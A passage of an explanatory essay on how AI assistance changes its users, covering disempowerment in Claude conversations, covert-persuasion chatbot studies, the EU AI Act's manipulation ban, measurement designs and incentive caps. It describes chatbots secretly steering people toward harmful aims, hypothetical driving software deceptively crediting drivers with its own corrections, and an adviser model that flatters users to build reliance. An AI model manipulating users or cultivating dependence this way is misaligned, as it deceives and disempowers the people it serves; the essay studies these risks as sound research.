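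The accounts differ most on the tutor and the assistant. The tutor is worse if the main concern is secrecy, but the assistant is worse if the main concern is the system's goal. A designer who checks only for secrecy could therefore approve a product that openly makes people dependent.

### What users approve of in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about whether people approve of AI help that may be bad for them. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of them, including Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

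They looked for conversations that could disempower the user, which they define as moving someone toward false beliefs about reality, value judgments that are not authentically their own, or actions that conflict with their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level.

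Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. In these cases, the assistant had usually agreed enthusiastically with something the user already believed, such as that they were the target of a conspiracy. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

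About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

These figures describe what could happen to a user, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. In some of the latter, people had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the AI and regretted it at once. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret something may never tell the chatbot.

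The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Users who showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own gave ratings well below average, often because they had come to regret it.

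These ratings do not prove that people prefer to be disempowered, because each one covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who asks whether their partner is being unfair may be grateful for any sympathetic answer. Still, if people disliked disempowering help when they got it, the ratings should have been lower.

An assistant learns from such ratings only if its developer trains on them. Developers commonly train a preference model, a program that predicts which responses people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 responses to each, and had the preference model pick the best from increasingly large samples.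 If the model favoured disempowering replies, their share among its picks should have risen as the samples grew, but it changed little.

On these prompts, the preference model gave the assistant little incentive either to disempower people or to avoid doing so. The grader that classified the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect. The test also scored one reply at a time, so it cannot show whether an assistant trained on months of use would learn to make people dependent.

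Sharma and colleagues count losing a skill as disempowerment only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. In their example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. By that standard, someone who needs software to eat with a robot arm has lost nothing important, while a driver who can no longer tell that the automation is failing has probably lost something that matters.

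### Whether consent, later approval or benefit excuses hidden steering

Some hidden influence seems to do people good. Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation, where registrations rise greatly if people are donors unless they opt out. The policy relies on many people never changing the default. Someone who accepts it could also accept a tutor that makes practice harder without telling students, especially if they would learn less by second-guessing every nudge.

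The objection from autonomy is that people should make their own decisions, even if someone else could get them a better result. A more practical objection should worry even people who care only about results. The influencer decides what counts as a benefit and may be wrong. A user with a good reason to want the other bottle can object to a push they know about, but if the steering is hidden, they won't know to object and nobody will correct the mistake.

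A user's consent is a better justification for reshaping them than the benefit to them. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person could ask a recommendation system to get them to learn more mathematics. Similarly, someone who signs up for lessons in a car that seeks out difficult turns knows in general what the car is doing, though not at every moment. That general knowledge may be enough even for Susser and colleagues, who argue that people can weigh an influence once they know about it.

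But consent only covers what the person understood. A user who agrees to "personalised assistance" has not agreed to become dependent on it.

Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. But the influence may itself have changed how users answer the second question. Most of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who had adopted distorted beliefs went on believing them, and their conversations got good ratings. So approval is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong, although regret is good evidence that something did. Approval is stronger evidence if it matches what the person said they wanted beforehand.

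Designers can often avoid manipulating users by telling them how the system is meant to influence them. When Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot asked to rotate the table clockwise, everyone went along with it. Being open would not have worked for Sagheb and colleagues' drone, which relied on keeping people uncertain about its aims. Steering that works only while people are unaware of it gives some reason to think they would refuse it if asked.

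### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The Commission has also issued guidelines on how it interprets the ban. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes these guidelines as non-binding.

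According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
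4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, so a company could break it with software that learned to manipulate people in training. The guidelines make an exception if the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. In these respects it is broader than Susser and colleagues' definition, but it is narrower in requiring significant harm. A tutor that secretly steers its students to their benefit may be manipulating them in the philosophical sense, but it does not break this law.

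A gradual loss of skill could count as harm under the guidelines, because the factors for assessing harm include cumulative effects, how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible. But three other conditions are difficult to meet.

- **Technique.** Ordinary lane keeping or a blended joystick makes a task easier. It does not exploit a bias or deceive anyone merely because the user gets less practice. Blended corrections are easy to miss, but they act on the arm's motion and are not meant to sway a decision.
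- **Decision.** Losing a skill is not a decision. Someone would have to show that the system led the person to decide something, such as to stop practising or to drive in conditions they could not handle.
- **Harm and cause.** The guidelines list physical, psychological and financial harm. Skill loss would have to lead to one of these, for example through a crash or a lost job. Proving the cause would be hard when even researchers lack long-term studies with a baseline and a comparison group. If the skill comes back within minutes, as it did for Ammons's trainees, the harm may also be too easily reversed to be significant.

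Ordinary deskilling almost certainly falls outside the ban, but a product that misled people about their skill might fall within it. Suppose a company trains driving software to maximise subscription renewals, and the software learns to credit drivers with corrections it made itself. Drivers believe they are improving and stop practising, and one is seriously injured in a crash after switching the help off. That would involve a deceptive technique, a decision based on it and a serious injury, and the company could not defend itself by saying nobody had planned the deception. It would have a better defence if it had tested for the problem and tried to prevent it.

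Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban could matter for assistive robots because many of their users have disabilities. A robot that pushed hardest against users whose disability made it hard to push back might be exploiting a vulnerability, but the ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

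Critics think the Act does too little about gradual changes in users. Franklin and colleagues objected that a 2023 draft protected behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what people want now, and the harmful behaviour might follow only much later, when the connection is hard to establish. The final wording still refers to behaviour. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers significant harms that build up over time, but doubts that it will prevent harm from months or years of chatbot conversations in which each exchange seems insignificant. Krook adds that telling people they are talking to an AI does not solve this and may even make them trust it more.

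## How to measure change in a user

Regulators and designers can act on a gradual change in users only if someone can measure it. De Winter and colleagues say that proving a loss of skill requires a long study in which one group keeps using the automation and another agrees to do without it, which is hard to arrange. That study would measure only skill, so a full test must also measure strategy and reliance separately.

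### A test in five stages

Suppose researchers want to know how a car that blends its own steering with the driver's changes the people who drive it. They could run this test in a simulator:

1. Everyone drives a set route without help until their scores stop improving. They also drive a short stretch with the help on at α = 0.5, to record how they use it at first.
2. The researchers assign people at random to weeks of practice at α = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, or to a control group that practises alone for just as long.
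3. Straight after the last practice session, everyone takes a withdrawal test, driving the set route without help. They then repeat the short assisted stretch.
4. A month later, everyone takes the withdrawal test again.
5. Everyone then drives a road they have never seen, still without help.

Testing several assistance strengths helps establish the cause. If unassisted driving gets worse as α rises, the assistance is a more likely explanation than, say, boredom. The researchers can also check the simple learning model described earlier, which predicts that raising α from 0.5 to 0.8 does more damage than raising it from 0 to 0.5.

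A test a month later shows whether an effect lasts. An earlier study found that a guiding steering wheel improved short-term learning, and *The effect of haptic guidance, aging, and initial skill level* examined whether people kept the benefit for a week. Testing people on a new road shows whether they learned to steer or only memorised the bends of the set route.

The first withdrawal test gives people practice without help, which may restore some of the skill before the second test. To avoid this, half of each group could skip the first test.

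### Estimating the effect on skill

The measure of skill is the change in a group's unassisted performance minus the change among controls. In an invented example, researchers measure how much each car wanders from side to side. The assisted group's average rises from 24 cm at baseline to 28 cm at the withdrawal test, while the controls' average falls from 24 to 23 cm. The difference between the two changes is 5 cm.

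effect = (28 − 24) − (23 − 24) = +5 cm

Simpler tests would give different answers, or the right answer by luck.

| What the researchers compare | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted group, before and after | +4 cm | Misses the 1 cm that drivers gain by practising alone |
| Both groups, after only | +5 cm | Correct only because both groups started at 24 cm |
| Assisted group, with the help still on (say, 12 cm) | −12 cm | Credits the driver with the machine's steering |

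The 5 cm effect consists of 4 cm of lost skill and 1 cm of missed learning only if nothing else changed. If boredom made everyone 2 cm worse, the assisted drivers lost 2 cm of skill and missed 3 cm of learning, which still adds up to 5 cm.

A control group can reverse the conclusion. To measure mental effort, Miller had drivers press a button whenever a small motor vibrated against them. Between the second drive and the seventh, the lane-keeping group's responses became about 78 milliseconds faster, which on its own looks like an improvement. But the manual group's responses became 125 milliseconds faster. The lane-keeping group therefore improved by 47 milliseconds less, which suggests that these drivers found driving more demanding once the help was gone.

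An estimate also needs a margin of error. If the standard deviation of individual drivers' changes is 8 cm, a study with 30 people per group would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 9.1 cm around the 5 cm effect. With ten per group, the interval would be −2.5 to 12.5 cm, so the researchers could not tell whether the help did any harm.

### Measuring strategy

Because the AI's help changes which situations users get into, researchers who want to measure a user's strategy have to compare responses to the same situation. In a driving study, for example, they could start the car 30 cm to the right of the lane centre several times during each assisted stretch and record what the driver does in the next second.

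| Driver's response | First assisted stretch | Last assisted stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Steers back toward the centre | 70% | 40% |
| Holds the wheel still | 20% | 50% |
| Steers further away | 10% | 10% |

A standard measure of the difference is half the sum of the absolute changes:

distance = ½ × (0.30 + 0.30 + 0) = 0.30

A distance of 0 means that the two patterns are identical, and 1 means that they have nothing in common. The distance is never negative, so even a driver whose habits have not changed will score a little above 0 by chance. The controls drive the same two stretches, so their typical distance is an estimate of this chance score. If it is 0.1, a distance of 0.3 probably reflects a real change.

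*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI systems that change what people want. The measure compares people's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline. If researchers cannot observe the preferences, they can compare how people act in a fixed decision context instead. The result depends on the baseline. For a teaching system, the paper suggests using a human tutor as the baseline, since a tutor also changes students.

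Sagheb and colleagues cite robotics studies that measured how robots influence people. Some removed the robot to see whether people behaved differently, and one measured how far people departed from their normal behaviour.

Mun and colleagues try to estimate what a driver believes about an automated car, on a scale from 0 (the driver expects it to push in) to 1 (the driver expects it to yield). Nobody can observe the true number, so they checked their software's estimates against values they calculated afterwards from the recorded drives. In the study with real drivers, the two typically differed by about 0.14 to 0.22. But both methods assume that a driver's belief follows a running average of how the car has merged, so they would tend to agree even if that assumption were wrong. A more independent check would be to ask drivers now and then whether they expect the car to yield.

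### Measuring reliance

Researchers can measure reliance by what users attend to, how often they check the machine, and what they do when it is wrong.

Eye trackers record where drivers look, but a driver can look at the road without taking it in. De Winter and colleagues describe a more direct test of awareness, in which researchers pause a simulation and question the person about the scene. As an example of measuring whether people check a system's advice, they cite a 2008 experiment by Bahner and others with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Operators who followed the software's wrong advice more often were also less likely to check its advice against the raw sensor readings.

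Researchers who study automated advice distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no advice came. In shared steering, a driver makes the first kind of error by letting the car steer toward an obstacle, and the second by failing to steer when the help stops.

To test for the first kind, researchers need trials with correct help as well as wrong help. A useful score is

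discrimination = share of wrong corrections resisted − share of right corrections resisted

A driver's score is the share of wrong corrections they resist minus the share of right ones they resist. A driver who resists 80% of the wrong corrections and 10% of the right ones scores 0.7. One who resists 80% and 70% scores only 0.1, because they resist most corrections whether right or wrong. The control group should take the same test. If they can't resist the wrong corrections either, the machine may be too strong.

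Deliberate failures are too dangerous to stage on a public road, and in a simulator people may pay less attention because nobody can get hurt. People will also watch for a failure if they know one is coming or have already been surprised by one. The best test is therefore a single unannounced failure at the end, but this gives only one yes-or-no result per person. If 10 of 20 people miss the failure, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

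An unannounced failure also involves deceiving participants. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, a study in which chatbots tried to change people's beliefs without revealing their aims. They got approval from an ethics board, avoided high-stakes topics and told everyone the truth at the end.

### After-effects, chosen exposure and missing baselines

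After-effects like those on the treadmill can make people steer badly for a few minutes after they lose steering assistance. In *Should drivers be operating within an automation-free bandwidth?* (2015), Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter had 32 people drive a simulator with different kinds of steering guidance and switched it off unexpectedly near the end of each trial. Continuous guidance left short-lived after-effects, while guidance that acted only when the car strayed from the centre left none.

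An after-effect is hard to distinguish from a lost skill because people can also recover a rusty skill within minutes. The delayed test helps because an after-effect should be gone a month later, while a lost skill should still be missing unless the person has practised. But drivers practise whenever they drive their own cars, so the test works better for something people do only in the laboratory, such as steering a robot arm.

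Outside the laboratory, drivers choose how much help to use, and those who use it most may have been worse drivers from the start. Comparing existing groups can mislead in other ways too. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared the manual flying of long-haul and short-haul pilots, but De Winter and colleagues point out that the two groups flew different types of aircraft.

If researchers cannot make people use the help, they can offer it to a random half. Suppose 60% of the drivers offered help accept it, and the offered group, including those who decline, wanders 3 cm more on average than the drivers who got no offer. If the offer has no effect on those who decline, the average effect on those who accept is 3 / 0.6 = 5 cm.

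When few people use a device, as with assistive arms, a study may have only six participants. Researchers can test each person repeatedly and introduce the help in a different week for each. If every participant's unassisted steering changes soon after their help begins, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. Switching the help on and off for the same person is less informative, because habits from one period carry over into the next.

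Someone who learned to drive with steering help has no unassisted baseline. Researchers could follow new learners from their first lesson, or ask a random half of experienced users to do without the help for a few months. The second option measures how much skill people can gain by practising without the help, which may differ from how much they lost by using it. It is also unsuitable for people who need a robot arm to eat. They should do only short unassisted sessions, on tasks that do not matter to them.

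### What a measured change says about manipulation

Suppose two robot-arm users each show a strategy distance of 0.3. One changed strategy after reading in the manual that a short, early push works best. The other has stopped objecting because the arm keeps going to the bottle it rates higher. The distance is the same, but only the second case raises any suspicion of manipulation.

Measures of belief have the same limitation. Shen and colleagues asked 1,035 people to rate a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average, but an honest argument can also change someone's mind. The researchers did not test whether the changes lasted.

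The study also scored the conversations with existing tools for detecting manipulative or persuasive language. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change (less than 0.05), and the ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Researchers therefore cannot assume that manipulative wording changed a user's beliefs, or that manipulation caused a change they measured.

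Researchers also need to know what the system was optimising, what users knew about it, and whether they endorse the change once someone explains it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) comes close to collecting all of this. In its experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice while it secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as steering them toward risky investments. About half saw labels that exposed the chatbot's tactics and aims. The beliefs of people who saw labels moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't.

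The 12-point difference is more reliable than either figure alone. The researchers offered people topics on which they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, even without any attempt to persuade them. That rise would affect both groups about equally.

Smith and colleagues knew the chatbot's aim because they had written it, but outside investigators would have a harder time identifying it. When two of the researchers labelled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. For an assistive robot, investigators would need to see the objective that its software maximises. They could then remove any reward for getting the user to give way, and check whether the robot still pushes the user.

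Researchers have to ask users what they know before explaining anything to them. Smith and colleagues asked people what they thought the chatbot was trying to achieve, then revealed its aim and had them rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, so some people evidently thought less of the advice once they knew its purpose. But participants did not rate the original statement again, so the experiment does not show how far their beliefs moved back.

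Researchers testing shared control could also show users how their steering had changed and why, then let them keep the current settings, choose weaker help or practice without help. Because this choice would affect the assistance they get, it would be better evidence of what they think of the change than a questionnaire, which they might answer just to be polite.

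## How to limit change in a user

If measurements show that a machine is changing its users, someone has to decide whether to stop the change. Designers can cap the change or remove the software's incentive to cause it, and regulators can set rules for how people use the machine. Researchers have studied caps and incentives mainly in theory and simulation. Rules already apply to pilots and drivers, but the rules for drivers protect their attention rather than their skill.

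### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes a cap that it calls bounded influence. At each step, designers measure the gap between people's preferences under the system and under a baseline, as described earlier. The system must then meet two conditions:

- sum of the gaps over all steps ≤ B
- gap at any one step ≤ cap

Suppose the budget B is 0.30, the cap is 0.05 and each step is a week. A system that keeps people at a gap of 0.05 uses up the budget in six weeks, while one that keeps them at 0.01 takes 30 weeks.

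People kept at a gap of 0.01 may have changed only once, in the first week, but the budget keeps shrinking because the formula adds up how far they are from the baseline each week, not how far they moved that week. The cap's formula also limits the size of the gap, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change, so people could move the full 0.05 in a single week. If the gap instead grew by 0.01 a week, the system would break the cap in the sixth week, after using only half its budget. To limit speed, designers would have to cap the weekly increase in the gap.

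The formula also compares averages, so if designers average over all users, a car that makes half its drivers bolder and the other half more timid could show no gap. The constraint covers preferences, not skills. To protect skills, designers would have to replace preferences in the formula with unassisted performance and give people regular withdrawal tests. The paper is a theoretical sketch and does not test the constraint on anyone.

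The baseline can determine whether the cap blocks learning that people want. Suppose an AI tutor gets a student to enjoy mathematics. If the baseline is having no tutor, the student differs from it for as long as the enjoyment lasts, so the budget eventually runs out. The student would then have to lose interest again for the tutor to comply. Using a human tutor as the baseline avoids this if the AI is about as inspiring as a person. But an AI that inspired students more than a human tutor would still use up its budget, because good changes count against it in the same way as bad ones.

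The paper leaves open who should choose the baseline. A company might choose the previous version of its own product. If the cap let each yearly version move people 0.05 from where the last one left them, they could end up 0.50 from where they started after ten years without the company breaking it. A regulator could set a stricter baseline, but would have to judge how people ought to develop. Users could exempt changes they had asked for in advance, but someone would still have to set the baseline for everything else. The paper also acknowledges that comparing people with how they would develop without the system is not enough if that development involves addiction or violence.

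### Penalties and blocked paths

A cap on change still lets software benefit from changing people up to the limit. Researchers have developed another approach, partly for recommendation systems, that removes this benefit. A recommender that plans over a long period can raise its score by shifting people's tastes toward whatever is easiest to supply.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses simulated users to test a penalty for changing people's preferences. The method predicts how a recommender would change those preferences and penalises changes that take them outside a range the designers consider safe. The table shows how well recommenders trained in a simulator satisfied different versions of the users' preferences.

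| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had after the recommender influenced them | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Those users had at the start | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 |

Without the penalty, the recommender scored well only when judged by the preferences it had helped to create. The penalty reduced that score by about 14% and greatly improved the other two scores. With real people, the result would depend on how accurately the software predicted how they would change, and designers would still have to decide which changes were safe.

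The penalty must also be large enough to change what the software chooses. In the earlier example of an assistant that can explain or just answer, answering earned 16.8 points a month and explaining 9.9, because people who got answers made ten more requests. A penalty of 0.5 points per extra request would leave answering ahead, at 11.8. A penalty of 0.7 would bring it down to 9.8, so the software would explain.

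*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes a way to block the incentive instead of outweighing it. Designers mark part of the world as "delicate", which means the software should not use it to gain reward. In the assistant example, the delicate part would be how much the user learns. The software then scores an action only by the effects on reward that don't pass through the delicate part. It calculates this score by simulating the action while keeping the delicate part as it would have been under a default action.

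If the default is to explain, the user makes 11 requests in the simulation whatever the assistant does. Explaining then earns 11 × 0.9 = 9.9 points and answering earns 11 × 0.8 = 8.8. If the default is to answer, the user makes 21 requests, so explaining earns 18.9 points and answering earns 16.8. Explaining scores higher in both cases, so the choice of default doesn't matter here.

But software that has no incentive to change its users also has no incentive to avoid changing them. If users slightly preferred bare answers to explanations, this assistant would give bare answers, and users would learn less. The method also wouldn't prevent side effects that don't help the software meet its objective, such as people driving faster when they have steering guidance.

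### Resetting a relationship with an adviser

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies when software gains from making people rely on it. In one example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone.

In the model, a person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This resembles policy blending with ε in place of α, but designers set α, whereas ε is the user's habit. It changes from round to round:

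next ε = (1 − decay) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance. In each round, the system can answer or cultivate. An answer is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A cultivating message, such as a flattering one, is slightly less useful and loses c points of approval, but it raises ε. Higher reliance then earns the system k × ε points in every round, because people who rely on it question its replies less. (Oberman writes α for k.)

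The system also values a point in the next round at only γ points now. If reliance does not decay and the relationship has no end, cultivating pays when

γ > c / (kη + c)

With c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and k = 1, the threshold for γ is about 0.91, so a system with γ = 0.95 cultivates reliance. It stops after 64 rounds, when the person follows about 47% of its advice, because there is less reliance left to build. At γ = 0.99, it continues until the person follows about 90%.

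A periodic reset returns ε to 0 every n rounds, which gives the system less time to recover the cost of cultivating. The gain disappears if

kη × (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) ≤ c

The table applies this condition at γ = 0.95 to a system that cultivates in the first round.

| Rounds between resets | Approval lost now | Approval gained later |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 16 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| No reset | 0.100 | 0.190 |

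The system always answers when it is reset every 15 rounds, but starts cultivating the user's reliance when it is reset every 16. These limits are based on illustrative numbers, and the safe session length depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If each message built reliance ten times as fast, cultivating it would be worthwhile for the system in a session of only three rounds.

The model's biggest assumption is that a reset restores the person's independence. A company that deletes an assistant's memory between sessions cannot also delete the user's habits. If those habits survive, cultivating in one session can still be rewarded in the next. Deleting the memory might also remove useful information, such as how a robot arm should compensate for its owner's tremor.

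Oberman also considers a fixed ceiling on ε. A ceiling limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but a system can still gain by raising reliance to that level. Checking ε only at launch is worse, because someone who ignores the advice on the first day may follow most of it later. Resets and ceilings do not reverse the results of earlier advice, such as the sale of a house, and they do not protect skill. After a successful reset, the driver would stop following the directions automatically but might still be unable to find the way.

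### Telling pilots to practise

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert to airlines after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, warns that continuous use of the autopilot does not reinforce pilots' manual skills. According to NBAA (2013), the US business aviation association, it recommends flying by hand when the workload is low, including during cruise in some airspace.

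The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) added more detailed guidance for airlines. In the pilots' forum post *AC 120-123*, bLizZuE quotes its advice that pilots should at least periodically fly the whole departure and arrival by hand. The guidance also encourages pilots to practise with different combinations of aids, sometimes with the flight director off. Turning it off matters because Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots who follow it get little practice at reading the instruments.

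This advice does not legally require practice, and the EU's aviation safety agency says the recommendations in EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) are not mandatory either. But aviation has regular checks that can test whether the advice worked. The FAA (2022) asked airlines and training centres to reinforce manual flying in proficiency checks. For private flying, AVweb's *FAA Wants GA Hand Flying Skills Checked* reports that the FAA has directed instructors to make sure, during periodic reviews, that pilots can fly by hand if the automation fails.

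The simple learning model introduced earlier gives a rough idea of how much unassisted practice might help. With A = 0.98 and B = 0.1, someone who always has help at α = 0.8 eventually learns to correct 50% of a machine's fault alone. Making every fifth attempt without help raises this to about 64%, and making every second attempt without help raises it to about 75%. Someone who never has help reaches 83%.

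Practice protects only the skills that people practise. A pilot who flies by hand in calm cruise gets no experience of false airspeed readings like those that misled the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study. Harder exercises are safer in a simulator than in flight.

### Watching drivers' hands and eyes

The main rules for driver assistance are meant to keep drivers attentive. *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles* (Larkin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 all new vehicles sold in the EU must have a system that warns distracted drivers.

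Level 2 systems have stricter rules. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets conditions carmakers must meet to get these systems approved. Its original version requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and the direction of their gaze or head. The table shows how soon the car must give warnings at speeds above 10 km/h.

| Driver's behaviour | First warning | Stronger warning |
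|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | After 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road | 10 seconds later |
| Eyes off the road | After 5 seconds | 3 seconds later |

If the driver still does not respond, the car must start bringing itself to a safe stop within 10 seconds of the first stronger warning. A driver who looks away could therefore travel for up to 18 seconds, or 650 metres at 130 km/h, before the stop begins. If a driver causes more than one such stop, the car must lock them out of the system until the next start.

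The regulation also gives drivers some control. The system must be off whenever they start the car, and they must be able to turn it off at any time. They must also be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 5 kg.

Monitoring fails when drivers learn to pass the check without paying attention, as the Tesla drivers in the IIHS study did by nudging the wheel. Gaze checks are harder to cheat, but drivers could learn to glance up just in time. The regulation allows a car to count a driver as watching the road again after a glance of as little as 0.2 seconds, although carmakers must have a strategy for repeated short glances away. Lockouts don't deter everyone either, since one of the Tesla drivers kept triggering them.

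Even a perfect gaze sensor would miss a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges this in the regulation's introduction, along with the risk that drivers will supervise less as systems improve. UNECE also mentions reassessing drivers as a subject for wider policy, but the regulation places no requirements on drivers. Carmakers must provide instructions, but nobody has to check that drivers understand them.

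Newer amendments let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways and let the car overtake without the driver's confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The council objects that drivers will become less attentive while remaining legally responsible. Delegates from China and Norway asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, according to the meeting records in UNECE's *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026). The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems.

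A UNECE committee adopted the amendments in June 2026 (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The hands-off times in the table are therefore from the original version and do not apply to every system that authorities can approve under the amended one. The amendments also strengthen driver monitoring and require carmakers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These reports could supply some of the missing evidence.

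| Rule | Binding | Aim | Test of unassisted skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to pilots to fly by hand | No | Skill | Only through separate checks |
| Guidance on reviews of private pilots | Directs instructors | Skill | Yes |
| EU distraction warnings | Yes, for new vehicles | Attention | No |
| UN Regulation 171 | Yes, for approval | Attention | No |

None of these rules requires a driver who has used steering assistance for years to show that they can still steer without it. A short unassisted drive every few years would test this, but it would be expensive to organise for millions of people. The evidence of lasting skill loss among drivers is probably too weak to justify such a test yet.

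### Letting users choose how much help they get

Users could also set the assistance strength α themselves, so that no company or regulator would have to decide how much change is acceptable. A driver who wanted to stay in practice could lower α on quiet roads, and a stroke patient could lower it as their arm got stronger.

People may still choose more help than is good for them by their own standards, as the chess players with a help button did. Users of blended control may not know how much they depend on it. They could choose better if the machine occasionally showed them how they perform without help. They could also commit in advance, for example by setting a low α for the first ten minutes of every drive.

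Designers can make some of these choices easier by offering a teaching mode that lets the learner make useful mistakes, or guidance that weakens at high speeds. In both cases, users should know what the machine will do so they can plan around it or turn it off.

### The right to give up a skill

People often have good reasons to let a skill go. Someone who uses a robot arm at dinner may want to talk to their friends instead of concentrating on a joystick. Making them practise would take up their time and lead to some mistakes, all to preserve an ability they do not value. If the skill comes back quickly with practice, they lose even less by neglecting it.

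The argument for letting people give up a skill is weaker when other people bear the risk. A driver who cannot steer when the assistance fails may kill someone, so society has a reason to require some skill whether or not the driver values it. It is also weaker when people do not know what they have lost, like the airline pilots who overrated their instrument flying. A reasonable policy would let people give up a skill that others do not depend on, after they have seen how they perform without help.

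Disabled users may need strong help permanently, and limits designed for other people can harm them. An inattentive driver can still drive after a lockout, but a lockout could leave the owner of a robot arm unable to eat. Someone with weak hands may be unable to exert fifty newtons of force. If designers measured influence against life without the arm, new preferences gained through independence, such as wanting to eat alone, would count against the budget.

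Oberman's measure of lost control fits this case better, because it starts from what a person could have achieved without the system. Someone who could never eat unaided has little control to lose by that standard. But they can still become dependent on the manufacturer, which might raise its prices or stop repairing the arm.

For these users, limiting the manufacturer's incentives makes more sense than limiting the amount of help. The software should not be rewarded for making them more compliant, and the company should not be able to change how the arm responds without their agreement. They also need a backup for when the system fails. Practicing without help should be their choice, and what they want may change. Someone recovering from a stroke may want the help to decrease over time, while someone with a progressive disease may want it to increase. Both need a control for α that they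 can operate themselves.
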